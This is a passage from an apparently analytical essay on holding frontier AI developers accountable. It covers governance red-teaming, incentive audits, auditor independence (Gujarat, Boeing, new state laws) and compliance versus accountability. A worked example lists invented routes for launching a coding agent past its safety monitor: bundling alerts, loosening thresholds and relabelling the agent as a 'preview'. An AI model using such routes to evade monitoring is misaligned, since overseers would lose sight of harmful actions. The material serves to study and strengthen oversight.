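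The larger gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce hopes to come closer to this in early 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect model release decisions. METR's work at Anthropic already covers the company's practices, so its first reports should show whether an embedded evaluator can test a safety case's premises about the organisation.

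### Testing the organisation

Red-teaming began in war games. The Prussian army used red pieces for the enemy in the early 19th century, and American planners later had a "red team" play the Soviet Union. In AI, the term now usually means trying to get a model to misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that this is too narrow, and that a red team should also examine the organisation around the model, including its incentives.

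Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, defines governance red-teaming only in one row of a table, since his main subject is how boards should test business strategies that depend on AI. Governance red-teaming tests "oversight structures, controls, accountability mechanisms" to see whether they still work when someone is trying to defeat them, whereas red-teaming a model tests whether someone can induce it to produce unsafe outputs.

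At the coding-agent firm, a model red team would try to trick the agent into deleting a customer's data. A governance red team would instead try to get a dangerous version of the agent launched with every form correctly filled in.

A firm could do this in six steps:

1. **Choose the premises.** Pick two or three organisational premises from the safety case whose failure would sink the main claim.
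2. **Assign roles.** Typical ones are a launch manager with a deadline, a lawyer who looks for gaps in the rules, an engineer who controls the monitor and a shift leader with too few staff. Players get only the powers that the real person has.
3. **Set a goal and a budget.** The goal should be something the real person might want. The budget limits the players' time, money and helpers, and says whether they may lie.
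4. **Look for routes.** A route is a plan that satisfies the written rule while making the premise or the main claim false. (Avoision, discussed earlier, has similar tests.)
5. **Score the routes.** Estimate how much harm each would let through, how many people would have to cooperate and how long it would take anyone to notice.
6. **Repair and retest.** Change the rule, show the players the change and let them try again.

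When the exercise runs on a live system, the players should use planted harmful actions, and a senior person outside the test should know about it and be able to stop it.

The team also needs protection from managers its findings might embarrass. Janssen proposes that a board committee commission the work and receive the findings directly. Managers could correct factual errors but couldn't narrow the scope or soften the conclusions, and the team would report any refusal of access as a finding. These rules are sensible, but Janssen says nobody has yet tested his method.

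### A trial run

Suppose the coding-agent firm has kept the monitor's cautious threshold. It expects 2,100 alerts a day, and its staff can handle 600. It has hired more people, but they don't start until August, and the launch manager wants to launch on 1 June. The red team has to find a way to do this without setting off a trigger. The players have three days and may not falsify records. They come up with four routes (all the details are invented):

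| Route | Result | Harmful actions a day that nobody deals with | Time until someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the threshold | Fails the weekly test, missing about 20 of 50 planted actions | 40 | Up to a week |
| Have staff click "keep watching" on every alert | Fails because there are more than 600 alerts | 100 | One day |
| Bundle similar alerts in fives | Works until customers complain | 81 | About a week |
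| Call the new agent a "preview", which the safety case doesn't cover | Works | 20 | Possibly never |

Bundling turns 2,100 alerts into 420, well below the limit. Staff open each bundle, read the first alert and make a decision within the hour. The monitor still flags 95 of the day's 100 harmful actions, but staff read only about 19 of those alerts. They don't see the other 76, or the five actions that the monitor misses. The weekly test with planted actions doesn't reveal this, because it counts what the monitor flags, not what staff do about it. Customer reports would reveal it, since at the rate assumed earlier they would rise from three or four a week to about 57.

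The preview does less harm per day than bundling but could do more in total. It goes to a few customers and takes 20,000 unmonitored actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Bundling lets through about 530 extra harmful actions in the week before the firm stops it, and the preview would pass that total on its 27th day. A team that scored routes only by daily harm would mistakenly repair bundling before the preview.

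To deal with the preview, the firm could build its register of agents from the records of which software can log in to customers' systems, so that an agent appears on it whatever anyone calls it.

Fixing the bundling trick takes two attempts. The firm first counts and rechecks single alerts instead of bundles. When the players try again, the engineer moves the bundling into the monitor itself, so that five flagged actions come out as one alert that displays only the first. The new rule misses this because it treats the combined alert as a single one. The firm then changes the weekly test so that a planted action counts as caught only when a person has made the right decision about it. With four out of five flagged actions going unread, staff would catch nine or ten of the 50 planted actions, far too few to pass. This second fix should work against any trick that keeps alerts away from people,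 including ones the players haven't thought of.

### The radioactive-material tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has run this kind of exercise on real regulators. It tested whether someone planning a "dirty bomb" could buy radioactive material legally, or with papers that looked legal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license the buyers. GAO's investigators posed as buyers from invented companies, and GAO reported the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

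| Report | Attempts | Successes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two licence applications | One licence, from the NRC; GAO withdrew the other application when state officials planned a visit | The NRC briefly suspended licensing, then tightened its checks on unknown applicants, including visits or meetings |
| 2016 | Three licence applications | One licence, from a state | The NRC gave officials more training on site visits |
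| 2022 | Purchases from two vendors with forged licences | Both | GAO told the NRC to make vendors check such licences with the regulator at once |

In 2007 the fake company had little more than a mailbox, a telephone and a fax machine, and the NRC mailed it a genuine licence within 28 days. The investigators altered the licence to remove the quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them.

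By 2016 officials were visiting applicants, so GAO rented empty premises. Officials turned down two of the three fake companies, but the inspector for the third accepted its assurances about the security it would install later. The licence allowed a fairly small amount of material, but GAO used an altered copy to get a commitment from a second vendor. Together, the two orders would have reached the next category of danger.

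In 2022 the investigators didn't bother to apply. They forged the licences, paid for the material and refused the deliveries when they arrived.

Five applications and two purchases are too few to estimate how often a real criminal would succeed, but one success would be enough for a bomb-maker. The sequence is more informative than the totals, because after the NRC strengthened the application stage, GAO got through at the purchasing stage, much as the engineer in the trial run moved the bundling when the firm repaired its rule. If GAO had tested only in 2007, the site visits that followed would have left everyone believing that the problem was over.

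GAO had also altered a licence in its first test. The NRC set up a system for vendors to verify licences for the most dangerous quantities, but 15 years later the rule still didn't cover smaller quantities, which a buyer could combine into a more dangerous one. The NRC had reason to hesitate, because checking every small purchase would take hospitals and builders time and money.

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a trial in which someone posed as a launch manager and submitted a safety case with a known flaw to see whether the company's board or a regulator would accept it. METR's tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents come closest, but they mainly test software.

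That would take fairly little effort to try. An organiser could take an old safety case, plant ten flaws, such as a catch rate measured at an outdated threshold, and count how many the reviewers find. Janssen suggests a similar test of his own method, in which some boards consider a strategy with a red team's findings and others without them.

### Why a test can still fail

GAO could test the NRC without its permission, but an AI developer decides which evaluators come in and what they see. A governance red team working under OpenAI's current terms for outsiders couldn't read Slack, where a manager would be likely to tell someone to bundle the alerts. The team could report this restriction, as Janssen recommends, but readers still wouldn't know what was in the messages.

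A team may also hold back criticism if the developer it is reviewing chose it. METR says it doesn't accept payment for its work with the companies, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for future access. Without corrupting anyone, a developer could end up with the most lenient evaluators after a few years by inviting back only those it found reasonable.

People in an exercise also don't always behave as they would at work. Someone playing the launch manager has no bonus at stake and may give up sooner than a real manager who has promised customers a date. A player can also propose something outrageous that a real employee would be too frightened to do. The firm could encourage more effort by asking former launch managers to play the part and paying them for each route that works. To check which proposals are realistic, it can ask its staff, anonymously, which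 routes they have already seen someone use.

Developers can also ignore the findings. Nothing obliged DeepMind to answer its reviewers. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses from the METR and Redwood pilot that affected its working safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators haven't verified this. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes a performance unless someone tracks each problem, fixes it and checks the fix. GAO couldn't force the NRC to act either, but it could publish what had happened and test the NRC again with another fake company.

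## Incentive audits and the choice of auditor

A governance red team finds ways round a firm's oversight, but the firm also needs to know which of its people have a reason to use them. In an incentive audit, the auditor works out what each person who writes, reviews or approves a safety case gains or loses by reporting bad news. There is no standard procedure for this yet, but an auditor could build one from methods that accountants, personnel departments and accident investigators already use.

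Auditors' incentives depend heavily on who hires and pays them. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in India, and most of the new American laws on AI auditing conflict with it.

### Building the audit

An incentive audit could have five steps:

1. List everyone who can alter, approve or stop the case, including people with no formal say, such as the engineer who sets the monitor's threshold.
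2. Write down what each of them gains if the launch goes ahead, including pay, shares, promotion and relief from a deadline.
3. Write down what each of them loses by reporting bad news, from an awkward meeting up to dismissal.
4. Look up past delays and overruled objections, and find out what happened to the people involved.
5. Change the worst incentives, or give the decision to somebody who doesn't have them.

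For the coding-agent firm, the first four steps might produce this (the details are invented):

| Person | Power over the case | Gains from launching on 1 June | Loses by reporting bad news | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch manager | Sets the date, picks the testers | $200,000 bonus | The bonus | Careers of managers whose launches slipped |
| Monitor engineer | Sets the threshold | Rise in share price | A good review from the launch manager | Threshold changes, set beside deadlines |
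| Shift leader | Reports response times | Very little | A reputation for coping | Refused requests for more staff |
| Head of safety | Can stop the launch | Rise in share price | Influence, if the alarm proves false | Launches stopped, and stops reversed |
| Outside auditor | Signs a report on the case | Nothing directly | Next year's contract | Auditors the firm dropped, and their findings |

The bonus is the obvious problem, but the engineer's performance review may be worse. The reviewer has the most to gain from a monitor that raises few alarms, and the engineer is able to make it raise fewer. The firm could fix this quickly by having someone else write the review.

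Shares are harder to deal with because nearly everyone has them. Suppose the head of safety owns $2 million of the firm's shares, and announcing a delay would cut their price by 4%, which is $80,000 of her money. The delay would also lower the chance of a disaster that wipes out 80% of the firm's value from 2% to 1%, but that is worth only $16,000 to her (1% of 80% of $2 million). Her shares give her some reason to be careful, but five times as much reason to keep quiet. If she can't sell for several years, a temporary fall in the price matters less, and she might do better by announcing the delay.

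Auditors can check these guesses about incentives against the firm's records. For example, a firm may pay bonuses for launching on time but still promote people who delay a launch for a good reason, which makes the bonus less worrying than it looks.

Promotion records are hard to interpret when few people have objected. Suppose eight people objected to launches over three years and the firm promoted one of them, compared with a quarter of their colleagues. Even if objecting had no effect on promotion, at most one of the eight would be promoted about 37% of the time. The auditor therefore has to read the individual cases and talk to the people involved, including those who have left.

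Illinois's new AI law will soon require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, update the reporting employee every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An incentive auditor could compare those summaries with the original reports to see whether bad news is toned down before it reaches officers and directors.

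In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines safety cases for individual systems sitting inside a larger case about the organisation, which would cover outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. The firm could record the findings of its incentive audit once, in this larger case, and refer to them in the case for each new agent.

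### Internal audit

Internal auditors may be the best people to audit incentives, because companies are reluctant to show outsiders their pay records and performance reviews. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that checks how well a company manages risk and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. Internal auditors don't build products or help product teams manage risk, so they shouldn't end up auditing their own work.

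Schuett thinks internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries, although well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for it. He concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people doing it.

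A chief executive could capture the head auditor simply by setting the auditor's bonus. To prevent this, the board can set the bonus itself and require a vote before anyone dismisses the auditor. These protections help less if the directors own shares that would fall on news of a delay, so the table of incentives should include the directors too.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance, such as who can approve a release or overrule an objection. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost less, and they stay current longer because companies seldom change who decides what.

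An incentive audit is mainly a governance audit, but it goes out of date faster than most because every launch brings new deadlines and bonuses. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would examine the incentives behind roughly one launch in three. The firm could redo the table before each launch and do the slower search through old records once a year.

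They also see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. For an incentive audit, the chief auditor could keep the personnel files and give the outsiders only what they need. The EU's code of practice allows this. Developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks, and must report the results to the board or its equivalent, but they can choose who does the work.

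### When misreporting pays

Once an auditor knows what people gain from a false report, the next step is to compare that with what they risk. In the simplest model of deterrence, misreporting doesn't pay when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose an honest safety case would delay a launch and cost the firm $400 million, and the maximum fine for a false one is $1.2 billion. The expected fine is larger than the cost of the delay only if the chance of detection is more than one in three, because a third of $1.2 billion is $400 million. If the regulator catches only one false case in ten, the fine has to be more than $4 billion.

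Using the maximum fine makes the condition look easier to meet than it is. Suppose the regulator can prove 60% of the false cases it detects and usually imposes half the maximum. The expected fine after detection is then $360 million, less than the firm gained, so the firm would profit from misreporting even if the regulator detected every false case.

A penalty that deters the firm may not deter the launch manager. Suppose the firm's only response to a false report is to take back the manager's $200,000 bonus. A manager who lies and gets caught is then no worse off than one who told the truth and missed the date, and a manager who doesn't get caught keeps the money, so taking back the bonus can't deter lying by itself. If the manager would also lose a job worth $600,000 more than the next best one, lying stops paying once the chance of detection passes one in four (0.25 × ($200,000 + $600,000)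 = $200,000).

The model leaves out a lot. A firm that lies may lose customers as well as pay the fine, and a company can't serve an executive's prison sentence. The model also assumes that everyone decides by weighing gains against losses, although many people wouldn't sign a false safety report for any likely bonus.

Those people matter even to a firm that does calculate. Suppose a false report needs the cooperation of five employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), enough to deter the firm in the first example. If the firm frightens its staff until each has a 5% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 23%, and the firm again gains by lying. Brundage suggests that rewards for whistleblowers, which he says have worked in finance, could also be useful in AI.

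Motivated reasoning is a more awkward omission. People who sincerely believe a slanted report think there is nothing to detect, so a bigger fine may not change what they write. It might lead them to check more carefully or to avoid looking.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its more polluting plants to have environmental audits by outside firms. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

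They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group kept the usual arrangement, and the other had a new one with four changes:

- each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff remeasured the pollution at a random sample of plants;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

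Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, as one would expect from auditors who knew what result their client needed.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, although more honest audits could easily have improved the regulator's statistics without reducing pollution. The drop was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants, but most of it came from the plants with the highest readings.

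Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant. The remeasurements made false readings more likely to be detected, which gave the auditor a reason to be accurate. A government that copied only the fixed fee shouldn't expect the full effect.

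AI audits differ from emissions audits in two important ways. First, a second engineer can check an emissions reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked similarly, such as how many alerts the night shift answered in an hour, but whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a judgement on which two honest experts could disagree. Second, there are only a few frontier developers, so if auditors were assigned at random, each would soon have seen most of the industry's secrets. Even so, a regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have someone repeat the measurable parts of a few audits each year.

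### Boeing's delegated reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing's "authorised representatives" did this work for the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its final report on the aircraft's design and certification (2020), the US House transport committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. Of the Boeing representatives who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

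An engineer can feel pressure and resist it, so a survey of perceptions doesn't show that 39% of the approvals were unsound. But the second figure means a count of formal complaints would have been badly misleading. An incentive auditor who found few complaints in Boeing's files would have needed something like this anonymous survey to interpret the low count.

The committee also described cases in which representatives knew of a problem and didn't tell the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

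Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the certification simple. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. An incentive auditor who read that contract would have known which technical judgements to check first.

In late 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees of the largest manufacturers represent it, and made it unlawful for managers there to interfere with the representatives' work. This keeps the expertise of people who know the aircraft and changes some of their incentives, though those at Boeing are still paid by the company.

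### The new laws on AI auditors

Several American states have legislated for outside checks on AI developers. Many proposals for such checks involve independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to assess developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the general idea "regulatory markets". Ball (2025) proposes a version in which developers could opt in to private certification and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

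In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A verifier that wants to keep its clients then has a reason to set low standards. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason, and they reported that hardly any plants exceeded a limit when more than half did. Shielding certified developers from lawsuits would make the problem worse, because a more valuable certificate gives developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

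In Fortune (2026), Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argue for licensed verifiers because other risky industries don't let companies judge themselves. They point out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts are clean. That is a good argument for having auditors, but it doesn't answer the institute's objection, because public companies pay their auditors. They also mention that Boeing isn't the only body to decide whether its aircraft are fit to fly. This is a weaker example, since the 737 MAX was certified under that system before its two fatal crashes.

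Connecticut enacted a cautious version in May 2026. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026), the consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for a pilot scheme to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute must evaluate the scheme and make recommendations. The Institute for Law & AI says a certificate would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The pilot would be a good chance to repeat the Gujarat experiment on a small scale by assigning verifiers at random to some companies and letting the rest choose their own.

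Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins put the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million. California passed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on auditors in general.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
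| What it does | Requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers | Lets the state designate expert verifiers, whom developers may use if they wish | Requires auditors of AI controls needed under state law to register |
| Timing | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 |
| Payment | The developer pays, and the fee can't depend on the result | The assessed firm may pay market rates, and the fee can't depend on the result | Reasonable pay doesn't count as a conflict by itself |
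| Main safeguard | Access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions | Procedures for suspending or ending a designation | Limits on auditors' ties to their clients |

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, who must have no other financial interest in the developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Banning fees that depend on the result is sensible, but plants in Gujarat didn't need to write a bonus into the contract to get clean readings. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year can guess what result the client would like.

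The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Such standards exist for financial accounts, but few people have applied them to a company's handling of catastrophic risk, so early auditors will have a lot of discretion.

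DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Those reports would help an investigator after an accident. A regulator could come closer to what worked in Gujarat by also having someone repeat part of a few randomly chosen audits, because auditors could then expect a check before anything went wrong.

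California's SB 813 is much milder than some of its supporters wanted. An earlier version would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Using a verifier is voluntary, which limits the damage a lenient one can do but also lets a developer with something to hide avoid the process.

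AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors can't assess their own work, and an audit firm can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject matter in a job at the client within the previous 12 months. The audit report to the client has to state any material gaps in the auditor's access, such as night-shift logs the auditor couldn't see. The law also protects employees who report misconduct by the auditor they work for.

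The rules on leaving for a job with the client are weaker. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops them seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who hopes to join the developer has much the same incentive to please it as one who hopes to keep its business, though a year's ban would put off some of the few people who understand frontier models.

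Congress is considering a similar measure, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. The Institute for Law & AI makes the same criticism of it.

### Changing who pays

The institute proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, whereas a certifier that does so may lose nothing for years. Insurers therefore probably have a better incentive to judge risk accurately, for losses they can cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurers also have few past disasters on which to base their prices. Brundage favours experimenting with insurance but doubts that cyber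 insurance, the nearest precedent, has been a great success.

Brundage now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI. He told Fortune (2026) that large companies buying AI models might demand audits before relying on them. These customers could also insist on choosing the auditor, which would remove the main conflict of interest without a new law. But they would mostly care about harm to themselves, and might not pay to find out whether a model could help somebody attack a stranger. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which have a stake in how audits develop. This doesn't make the arguments for audits wrong, but an incentive auditor would want to record it.

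A regulator that pays auditors itself has to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) argues that paying them for each violation they find can destroy the market. In the paper's model, good auditors spend more on their tools and staff. The government can't tell them from bad ones, but AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to be careful.

Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a bad one, and the government pays $10 million for every violation an auditor finds. Companies that face a good auditor behave well, so the good auditor finds nothing and loses $1 million. A bad auditor also finds nothing but avoids the extra cost, so auditors have no reason to do good audits.

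Bova et al. propose paying auditors every time unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose, using invented figures that follow the model's logic, that the fee is $2 million and a good auditor clears $1 million after expenses. A bad auditor working for a careless company loses the fee whenever the government discovers the miss. The bad auditor can expect $800,000 if that happens 60% of the time, which is less than the good auditor makes, but $1.2 million if it happens only 40% of the time. The scheme therefore works only if the government can check audits for itself, much as the Gujarat researchers did. Bova et al. also found that their incentives had weaker effects when about ten AI companies dominated the market, and frontier AI is more concentrated than that.

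### Private and public auditors

Private auditors can hire quickly, pay what AI specialists earn elsewhere, and drop a method as soon as it stops working. Their defenders also argue that reputation discourages leniency, since nobody needs a report from an auditor known for it. In Bova et al.'s model, private auditors struck a better balance between reducing risk and slowing harmless work than a government regulating companies directly.

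Reputation restrains an auditor more when it has more clients. Suppose each client is equally profitable, an honest bad report loses one of them, and exposure as a lenient auditor loses them all. Leniency then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is more than one divided by the number of clients. That threshold is 1% for an accountancy firm with 100 clients and 25% for an AI auditor with four. An auditor with a single client loses no more from exposure than from an honest bad report. Frontier AI has few large developers, so reputation is likely to be a weaker restraint there than in accounting.

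Public auditors don't need a developer to renew their contract, and they can obtain security clearances and legal powers to see sensitive material. But governments hire slowly and may lack the expertise. They also come under political pressure, especially if they want their own country's companies to win.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares who does the audits in nine areas: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe and uncertain, checking is costly, information is sensitive and a few firms dominate. Aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity are examples. Private auditors do most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts, where there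 are far more things to check and each mistake usually does less harm.

Stein and colleagues use this to propose a way of choosing an auditor. A government first decides how critical the audit is, then considers who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and picks the type of auditor that fits. For frontier AI, they propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that need inside access to a model and concern critical risks such as national security. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, most security work and simple tests from outside. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

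The comparison of the nine systems doesn't measure how well any of them works. It assumes that a system is effective when its auditors suit its risks, so it is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Civil aviation counts as having high public involvement, yet some of the people checking the 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees. A government could adopt the aviation model for AI, employ hundreds of auditors and still leave the crucial judgements to the developer's employees.

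Stein and colleagues' recommendation on governance audits also seems too relaxed for incentive audits. They would leave governance audits largely to private firms because the methods are fairly standard, and they would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standardised. Incentive audits have no standard procedure, and the people who choose the auditor may be the ones whose bonuses the auditor should examine. By Stein and colleagues' own reasoning, a public body should appoint the auditor, at least until someone has developed a standard procedure.

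The appointed auditor could still be a private firm, as it was in Gujarat. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer for a few years and pay the firm from a levy. The regulator would need far fewer experts to recheck a sample of the audits than to carry out all of them. Developers would lose the right to choose their auditor, and some would get one that knew less about their models than the firm they would have picked.

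## The difference between compliance and accountability

If an auditor, even one a regulator had picked, reported that the coding-agent firm kept every promise in its safety case, that would show that the firm complied, but not that it was accountable. A firm is accountable only if someone outside it can make it explain its decisions and can act if the explanation is bad.

### Actors and forums

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a parliament, a court or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts bad publicity as well as legal penalties, but the actor has to be at some risk.

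Publishing a safety case doesn't meet this definition by itself, because readers may have no right to a reply.

Suppose that at two o'clock one Sunday morning the firm's agent starts deleting a customer's database. The monitor flags it immediately. A night-shift worker reads the alert 50 minutes later and stops the agent, but the deletion took only 12 minutes. The firm has kept all three of its commitments: its tests showed a low rate of harmful actions, the monitor flagged this one, and staff acted within an hour. The customer would like to know why anybody thought an hour was fast enough, and every part of Bovens's definition could be missing:

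- **Actor.** "The safety team" signed the case. The manager who chose the one-hour limit has left, and nobody else will say the decision was theirs.
- **Forum.** The case is on the firm's website, where anyone can read it and nobody has the job of responding.
- **Duty to explain.** The firm publishes its response times every quarter because it wants to, and it can stop after a bad quarter.
- **Questioning.** The customer can ask for the alert log, and the firm can refuse.
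- **Judgement.** The auditor's contract covers whether staff met the limit, not whether the limit was any good.
- **Consequences.** A trade magazine calls the limit reckless, but the customers have signed three-year contracts and no regulator can fine the firm.

When dozens of people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. Bovens discusses this as "the problem of many hands". Outsiders can blame the whole organisation, its head, or each person for their own part, but all three options have flaws. A fine on the organisation may never affect the people who made the decision, and it may be unfair to blame a chief executive who heard nothing about it.

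Accountability, as defined, may not make anyone safer. A forum of people who don't understand software could question the firm at length and learn nothing. Bovens warns that heavy scrutiny can make an organisation obsessed with procedure. In this case, the firm would produce more paperwork about the night shift, perhaps without adding staff to it.

### How policies come apart from the work

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. If following one strictly would get in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. A developer might publish a safety case simply because serious developers have one.

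James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested Meyer and Rowan's theory in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), a study of large American companies that announced they would buy back their own shares, which investors wanted. Some never bought any back, and this was more common where top executives had power over the board. Some of those companies may have had a decent reason, such as a change in the share price, so a gap between policy and practice isn't always a pretence.

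Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can faithfully carry out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. The coding-agent firm did this on Sunday morning. Its staff weren't faking anything, and a compliance check would have found nothing wrong.

Auditors can make the problem worse. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations then put effort into being easy to audit. At the coding-agent firm, such an auditor would confirm that the firm had a rota, a written procedure and a signature for every shift, and managers would learn to produce tidy signatures. Power drew on examples from universities, hospitals and company accounts, mostly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, and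 he didn't measure how often audits failed. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that audits can change conduct when somebody remeasures the pollution.

Courts can also come to accept paperwork as evidence of compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without saying exactly what an employer had to do. Her survey of 346 organisations, published in 1992, traced the spread of equal-opportunity offices and written rules. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated these offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define the law they were obeying.

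Court opinions leave out the many disputes that people settle, so they may not represent how employers behave in general. Some of the structures did work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that making particular people responsible for diversity raised the share of women and minorities in management more than training managers about bias did.

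AI law leaves similar room for interpretation. A regulator who has never seen a good safety framework may start to treat any framework as proof of care, even one that provides only the paper safety Feakins and colleagues warn about.

### Who can demand an answer

The main arrangements for AI differ widely in how much accountability they require. England's law on tall buildings is a useful comparison because it also relies on safety cases.

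| Arrangement | Who may demand information | Who judges | What can follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety framework | Whoever the developer agrees to let in | The developer | Bad publicity, lost customers | In use |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, on terms the accord doesn't make enforceable | The auditor and a committee of the developer's board | Nothing in law | Signed in September 2026 |
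| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office receives set reports | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office for frontier AI | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission, which can also demand access to a model | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
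| Building Safety Act | The Building Safety Regulator | The regulator, tribunals and criminal courts | Orders, fines, prison | In force |

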